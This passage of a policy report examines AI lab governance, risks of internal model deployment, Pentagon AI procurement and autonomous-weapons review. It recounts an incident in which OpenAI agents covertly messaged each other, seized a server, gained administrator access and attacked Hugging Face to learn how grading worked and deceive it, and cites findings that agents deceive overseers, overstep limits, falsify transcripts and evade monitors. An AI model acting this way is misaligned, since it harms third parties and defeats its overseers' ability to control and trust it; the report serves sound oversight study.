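| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
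| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board; a first public report on the mission |

The lawyers found no outright breach. For the eight concessions in the second row, they mostly had no evidence either way.

The best evidence that the arrangement works is the May 2026 testimony of Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders don't know when or why this happened, whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether they hurt OpenAI.

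Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Extra staff probably wouldn't make up for the overlap between the boards. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they are overseeing their own decisions. Kolter is the only exception. By the lawyers' count, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to give the Foundation a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. It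 had not named one by September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the lawyers' main reason for questioning whether OpenAI puts its mission first. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server, the company made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. These were bad decisions, but they don't show that anyone weighed profit against safety, so "potentially noncompliant" is about the strongest conclusion the evidence supports.

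The lawyers could not establish whether the committee had heard of the earlier warning signs, although OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. They also could not find out whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, how "safety and security" issues are identified, or which directors OpenAI counts as independent. OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the review. It also gave no answer in October 2025 when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence (KPBS, 2025).

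### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders through two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains. The Trust can also remove the directors it elects. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, but its appointees became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes.

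The Trust had four trustees and an empty seat in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds.

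The trustees can't approve or stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus expressly denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They can advise, and they can change the board. Four new directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, but putting them in place would take time, and a release decision may take only days.

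The founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own, and any four of them can decide how to vote it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining. So if only three remain, two of them could still control most shareholder votes.

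*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the forum LessWrong, warned that the trust agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that pointed to a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of investors. The prospectus confirms that the Trust has real power over the board, but on thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust.

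The Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

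### What the share filings disclose

In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic tells buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Anthropic also warns that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from the buyers', according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It submitted a confidential draft to the securities regulator on 8 June 2026 but had not set a listing date, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that Altman has suggested a listing is unlikely before 2027. A public filing could reveal much of what Not For Private Gain was unable to find out, including whether the Foundation's power to appoint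 directors and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no trust or foundation above them. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Alphabet's management can therefore overrule DeepMind's head on any release, for safety or commercial reasons.

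At Meta, investors can neither force Zuckerberg to release a model he thinks is dangerous nor stop him from releasing one he thinks is safe. The same is true of Musk at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in early 2026 and listed its shares in June. SpaceX's directors also oversee its rocket and satellite businesses. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, which shows how easily a company can give up such a commitment when its owner controls the vote and no outsider has to agree.

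### When money presses the other way

The OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company, also has a financial interest in it. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and Not For Private Gain now puts it at close to $200 billion. A long delay to a major model could reduce the money the Foundation has for its charitable work. A scholar told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made a share offering difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

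Anthropic's founders can ignore impatient shareholders, but the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The founders also have fortunes at stake. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held roughly 240 million shares before the offering, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

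Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public-benefit duty. The shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. Investors may accept that Anthropic might put safety ahead of profit, or they may doubt that doing so will cost them much. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

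Eleven days later Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run. This is some evidence that a listed lab under its founders' control will give something up for safety, although Anthropic had already warned investors of a delay in its prospectus. It isn't evidence that the Trust or the board could have imposed a delay on unwilling founders, and neither is publicly known to have done so. Kolter's two delays at OpenAI are the closest known case at any of the five labs. The strongest check on record was external: two attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control.

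## AI models used inside companies before release

OpenAI's safety committee has clear power to halt a release. But a model can be used inside the company for weeks or months before anyone proposes releasing it, and for some models no one ever does. The usual checks on a frontier model, such as the system card and the outside evaluators' few days of testing, come with the release. Gomez and colleagues note that current external assurance largely does not cover the risks of in-house use before that point.

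### Why checks at release come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, describes how a frontier model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal it as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research.

The version that staff use can also be riskier than the one on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that labs often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. In-house models change continuously, so there is no obvious time to inspect them.

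A regulator may not know that a model exists if only employees use it, because it attracts none of the complaints, independent research or press coverage that a product on the market does. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now touch on in-house use, but Kwon and Casper found that regulators there still depend heavily on what companies tell them.

### Loss of control and concentrated power

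*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made an early case for treating in-house use as a separate danger. It argues that labs have a strong incentive to automate the work of AI researchers, because they are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff. Better models then speed up the research that produces still better models, and the leading lab pulls further ahead. Eventually it may gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling it.

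Stix and colleagues fear two outcomes. In the first, a lab unknowingly uses a "scheming" model, meaning one that covertly pursues its own goals, to help build later models. The model could gain access to more of the company's systems and might even replace the safety researchers who were supposed to catch it. In the second, the model does what its owners want. The company's research accelerates in secret, and its leaders gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

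Under one proposal, labs would test models for scheming before using them in-house, limit who can use the most advanced ones, and set up two internal bodies to supervise in-house use. Labs would also share test results with selected government agencies and draw up emergency plans with them.

Later evidence supports the premise about automation. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's statement that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's staff said a model called Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic used Mythos widely in-house during the later stages of the model's development. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

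These are the companies' own claims. The share of code written by AI also does not measure its share of the research, because somebody still has to choose which experiments are worth running and judge the results. A fourfold gain per employee does not mean that the whole lab does research four times as fast, since research also depends on computing power.

The prediction that labs would withdraw their best models from the market has not come true so far, although Mills' sources described a debate about it. There is little public evidence either way on the argument about concentrated power, which is hard to support or refute because it concerns events that outsiders wouldn't see.

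### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for the report and shared non-public information, including how they used the models in-house. xAI did not take part. Anthropic also let a METR researcher test part of its monitoring and security from the inside for three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues.

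METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, summarizes METR's assessment of the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools.) METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

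METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

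The researcher at Anthropic got past existing monitors with modest effort, though METR judged that current models would find this very hard.

METR could not establish everything independently, and relied partly on the companies' descriptions of their monitoring and their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. The statements about training matter because staff or software can check for signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought, the text in which frontier models work through hard problems. Training that text to look good would make it a much less reliable guide to what the model was doing.

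METR examined what each company was running at the time, without tying the assessment to any release, and argued that such reviews could take place periodically. This approach suits in-house use much better than testing a single model before its release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Less than two months later, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release check would have applied to it. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that only a small number of its staff used this model. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

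Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mid to late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a cyber evaluation, which they allow to continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
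| 5 July | After a server crash, staff find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI's responders, but their leaders miss the importance of the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Hugging Face knows of an attack but not its source; OpenAI is unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and that it has told law enforcement | The public, but nobody can name the model |
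| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI still doesn't know its own role |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI's responders, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack | Everyone |
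| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Everyone |

OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to discover its part in it. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI took about ten days from the start of the attack to tell Hugging Face that its models were behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, so the company might have worked out the rest without help. But Hugging Face had already found, stopped and announced the attack, and its records helped confirm the connection.

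OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out, but it released the details more slowly. OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "pre-release" in its 21 July announcement, then clarified a week later that the model was a prototype never meant for the public. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even the August report left out the specific instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

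The incident supports part of Apollo's argument. Agents inside a lab pursued an aim their developers didn't want, cooperated across tests that should have been isolated, and attacked another company without the lab's knowledge. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. Some of the agents ran on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra.

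The agents' behavior still fell some way short of the scheming that Apollo described. They were trying to pass a test, and they wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the software that graded them. OpenAI had not been using the automatic review system from its products in these evaluations. When it later ran that system on some of the records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The agents went unnoticed mainly because OpenAI wasn't monitoring them closely enough.

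METR's conclusions from May also hold up fairly well. OpenAI's staff had launched the agents themselves, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, and staff found the link to Hugging Face within about a day of starting to investigate the 19 July alert. The earlier investigation is less reassuring, because OpenAI cleaned up the compromised server on 5 and 6 July, but agents were exchanging messages again by a different route by 8 July.

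OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away the copies. This and the August pause in some in-house work on Astra show that a lab can halt in-house use when its management wants to. OpenAI's responders had also seen unusual activity on 27 June, but they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee contracted to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

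METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI wrote in both July and August that the models had gone to Hugging Face for solutions to the test. METR found instead that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass off those answers as honest work. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using the check that the agents were trying to fool.

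This difference matters for prevention because a lab can hide the answers better if agents break in to steal them, but has a wider problem with how agents respond to supervision if they break in to deceive whoever is grading them. The outsiders' contribution was important because OpenAI would have had little reason to publish the second explanation on its own initiative.

The visit was originally planned to last two days. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much broader set. METR significantly revised its findings after each return, and now estimates that it has records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The extra access greatly improved the investigation, but it depended on OpenAI continuing to invite the investigators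 back.

METR could not question the research model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it directly. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. However, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

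Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, to analyze them. Without AI, they could not have covered nearly as much material in six days. But the model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they concede that they often had to defer to it.

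METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage labs from inviting investigators in future affected some judgments in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

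The agreed scope is the most serious limit. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike did so as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers.

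Outsiders now know a good deal about why the agents acted as they did, but they mostly rely on OpenAI's account of why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and why the company resumed testing on 7 July. An investigator would need to question the people who made those decisions to find out whether the company's procedures had failed.

### What labs could disclose about in-house models

METR wants more of these investigations and, according to The Decoder, has called on labs to log cases of agents misbehaving and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The incident also increased pressure for embedded evaluators. Other researchers have asked what labs should disclose routinely, before anything goes wrong.

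The first difficulty is deciding which models count. If the rules covered only unreleased models, they would miss GPT-5.6 Sol running in-house without its usual safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to the reports that new laws require, therefore includes released models that staff use with greater abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. They sort the information a lab should disclose into four categories:

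| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How in-house models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of in-house computing they use |
| Usage | Which tasks they do; how long they run without human direction; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the lab monitors them; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors; results of tests for misalignment |
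| Governance | Which uses the lab prohibits; who has access; which behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond |

Before July 2026, the answers on usage and governance would probably have revealed the most about OpenAI. The company ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days, and left on-call staff to judge whether an alert was serious enough to stop them. Requiring a lab to describe how it plans to respond to alarming behaviour at least makes it write down a plan.

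One reasonable objection from labs is that the harder tests are expensive, because they need a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Labs already run many of these tests for releases, so the extra burden should be modest. But periodic reports are too slow to serve as a warning. About ten weeks passed between the agents' first messages in May and OpenAI's announcement, so a report every 90 days could have missed the entire episode.

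The objection about competition is stronger. A lab that discloses how it divides its computing power may reveal its research strategy, or reveal a new training run long before the model is released. If the figures show a big shift towards in-house research, rivals may speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues propose delaying publication and giving rounded or relative figures, with the sensitive numbers going only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality.

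On security, they similarly propose that the public see summaries and trusted outsiders see the details. Detailed descriptions of monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it, and METR conceded in 2025 that keeping a model's existence secret gives the model some protection. The proposal is sensible, but someone has to choose those outsiders, and the public would have to trust them without seeing the evidence.

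Charnock and colleagues admit they can't fully answer the objection about reputation. A lab that reports long unsupervised runs or thin human review may attract criticism and regulation, however carefully it words the summary. They argue that finding such problems early is in the lab's own interest. That is probably true over several years, but a manager with a release due next month may disagree.

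## How defence organisations choose and approve advanced AI

A defence ministry that buys a frontier model also has to decide which networks it can run on and what commanders may use it for. In the United States several offices share these decisions, but since 2025 much of the power has moved to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

### Who decides in the Pentagon

Michael has supervised the department's AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, since August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. DARPA also answers to him. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, set up seven priority projects in its January 2026 AI strategy. They report progress monthly to Michael and the deputy secretary. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also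 told Michael to create a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The armed services buy most of the equipment and train the people. Each combatant command runs operations in a region, such as the Pacific, or a field, such as space.

| Body | What it decides | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Technology priorities, and which internal rules to waive | The deputy secretary settles disputes that he can't |
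| Super Intelligence Office | How models reach users across the department, and how to measure speed and use | Other officials write the contract terms and share in security approval |
| DARPA | Which early research to fund | A service or a company has to take over the result |
| Army, Navy, Air Force and other services | What to buy in quantity | Congress provides the money |
| Combatant commands | How to use AI in their own operations | They rely on the services for most equipment and staff |

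In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in basic operation by October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Most of the procurement money would probably stay with the services, and Congress may have to legislate before the command gets its own budget and buying powers, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders have written that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. They also want each regional commander to choose a mix of systems suited to the region, according to MeriTalk's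 *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Outsiders can find out more about the offices than about the people in them. Vincent reports that by late November the Super Intelligence Office's website named only its head and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System. Maven, which Palantir built, combines intelligence from many sources and supports command decisions, so its manager is one of the more important AI officials in the department.

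### How DARPA takes an idea to a military user

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers, usually for three to five years, and they propose research for companies and universities to carry out. Each proposal has to answer questions that George Heilmeier wrote as DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. The manager must explain the aim, how people do the job today, what is new about the approach, who would benefit, what it would cost, and which interim tests would show progress. The agency's leaders approve or reject each proposal, and outsiders normally never hear about the rejected ones.

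After approving a programme, DARPA publishes a call for bids. Government reviewers assess the bids, and the agency often signs contracts with several competing teams. The work runs in phases, and a team that misses its targets can lose its funding for the next phase. A separate group, such as a government laboratory, often measures the teams' results. This is stricter than the usual practice at corporate labs, which run most of their own tests.

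The last step is to transfer the technology to a service or a company. Many programmes struggle here even if the research succeeds, because the services plan their budgets about two years ahead and may not have set money aside.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which taught AI to fly fighter aircraft, got further than most. In August 2020, a small company's software beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. AI software flew a modified F-16 in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against a second F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights seven months later and declined to say who had won. Safety pilots sat in the AI-controlled aircraft and, according to the organisers, never had to take over during the dogfights. The aircraft belonged to the Air Force's test pilot school, so the eventual user was involved well before the programme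 ended.

That software was built for one job, and DARPA does not train frontier models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave competitors access to their models for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws. The contest ended in August 2025.

### From a contract to a classified network

A commercial frontier model is finished before the Pentagon considers it, so the department's decisions start much later in the model's life. They usually come in roughly this order:

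1. The department signs a contract. In mid-2025 the AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A model can also arrive inside another supplier's product, as Anthropic's Claude did in Maven.
2. A cloud company hosts the model in a secure data centre.
3. Security staff check the system against the requirements for an Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information and Level 6 covers secret information. Level 7 is a semi-official term for networks above that, according to Breaking Defense (2026).
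4. A senior official signs an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the remaining security risk.
5. Network staff connect the system and issue accounts, and engineers may build the model into other software.
6. The supplier delivers new versions, and officials decide how much of the checking to repeat.

The $200 million figures were the most the Pentagon was prepared to spend, and actual spending may have been lower. The security approval mainly concerns whether the system protects the network and its data. A model could pass and still give bad advice about a target, so commanders need other tests before they rely on it for targeting advice.

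Newer AI suppliers say the military now gets them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The figure comes from companies that want the military's business. The report doesn't explain whether officials dropped any checks or simply stopped leaving applications in a queue, which would have very different effects on safety.

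Hegseth wants the newest models in use even sooner, within 30 days of their public release, and the strategy makes this a main criterion for future purchases. Thirty days is about 21 working days, and a voluntary standard recommends 20 for an independent evaluation alone. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that programme managers must also meet binding requirements in the 2026 defence authorisation act.

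### Eight companies and 1.3 million users

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Oracle joined later that day. The Pentagon had far fewer than eight frontier models to choose from, although the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing on which other companies' models run, and Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalising their contracts.

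Public sources also don't explain how the department chose Reflection. Republic World notes that one of Reflection's backers is a venture firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. That connection is a reason to want the selection criteria published, though it isn't evidence of favouritism.

Most staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first. ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the department, and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026 with clearance for Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had announced the ChatGPT plan in early February (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The department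 therefore took almost seven months to add one of the world's best-known products to an unclassified system, which suggests that neither the 30-day target nor the three-month figure is typical.

In its first five months, the platform had more than 1.3 million users, who entered tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Users averaged less than one prompt each per working day, so many people probably tried the platform a few times and stopped.

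*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports mixed accounts from users. One official said staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription, and complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the figure of hundreds of thousands of agents, unless the department counts very simple ones or gives the tools only to some users.

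ChatGPT Mil supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, and the Pentagon describes it as tailored to military needs. Neither the department nor the suppliers seem to have published a detailed account of how the military versions differ from the commercial ones. Outsiders don't know whether the military versions refuse fewer requests or whether anyone repeated the lab's safety tests after the changes.

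### Rules that favour speed

Hegseth wrote in his January strategy, which is still in force, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This trade-off is reasonable for drafting documents or planning deliveries, where staff can correct a mistake. It is much less reasonable for targeting, where a mistake can kill people before anyone notices it, but the sentence makes no exception for targeting. The strategy also requires the department's AI contracts to let the military use a model for any lawful purpose.

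In June 2026 Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed security agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". It also called for rigorous testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, whose companion framework had listed prohibited uses of AI. Commanders and agency heads are now responsible for lawful use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that this places accountability inside the chain of command and not with external regulators.

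Hegseth has also shortened some weapons reviews. In a memo of 28 September on systems for shooting down drones, he asked for legal reviews within ten days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough to review a new version of a familiar weapon, but lawyers would struggle to examine an unfamiliar AI system in that time.

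Some new rules add checks. Since 8 September, developers who use AI to write the Pentagon's software must treat the result as unverified, and a person must approve AI-written changes to functions that affect security or safety. For proprietary software, suppliers must guarantee that they won't train outside models on government data and must let officials audit how staff use the service, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

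### The autonomous-weapons directive

The Pentagon's strictest published rules on AI apply to weapons. The Department of Defense first issued *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version appeared. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets the department decide what counts as appropriate.

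An autonomous weapon that falls under the senior review needs approval twice. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, three officials must agree again, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research and engineering. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will work as commanders intend in realistic conditions, that operators can understand and control it, and that it will stop or prompt the operator for instructions if it can't complete an attack within the set time and area. Lawyers must review the weapon at both stages.

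Michael is one of the officials who must approve development, and Hegseth has also put him in charge of removing barriers to AI. He therefore has to promote AI and also judge whether a weapon that uses it is ready for development.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including some human-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. A provision drafted in Congress requires the secretary to notify legislators of waivers. It is unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board could go further. The directive is not a statute, so on a literal reading of the strategy the board could waive parts of it, but there seems to be no public example of it doing so.

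For frontier models, the directive's biggest gap is its definition of an autonomous weapon. A chatbot that reads intelligence reports and recommends a target to an officer doesn't meet the definition, because the officer still decides, even if he or she has only seconds to check the recommendation. The senior review therefore doesn't cover probably the most consequential current military use of these models. If a developer did put a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, the directive's requirement for new tests after changes would be hard to reconcile with monthly updates.

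Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026, by 3 September. No new public version seems to have appeared by the start of December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a narrower revision because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

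The department's 2020 law-of-war directive, 2311.01, provides a separate basis for legal review. It seems to remain in force, since the Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memo from June, still lists it as a reference. But there is little evidence of how any of these reviews work in practice. The department has been largely unwilling to discuss which weapons it has reviewed under 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether, or how often, reviewers have refused a weapon.

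### Britain's wider rule

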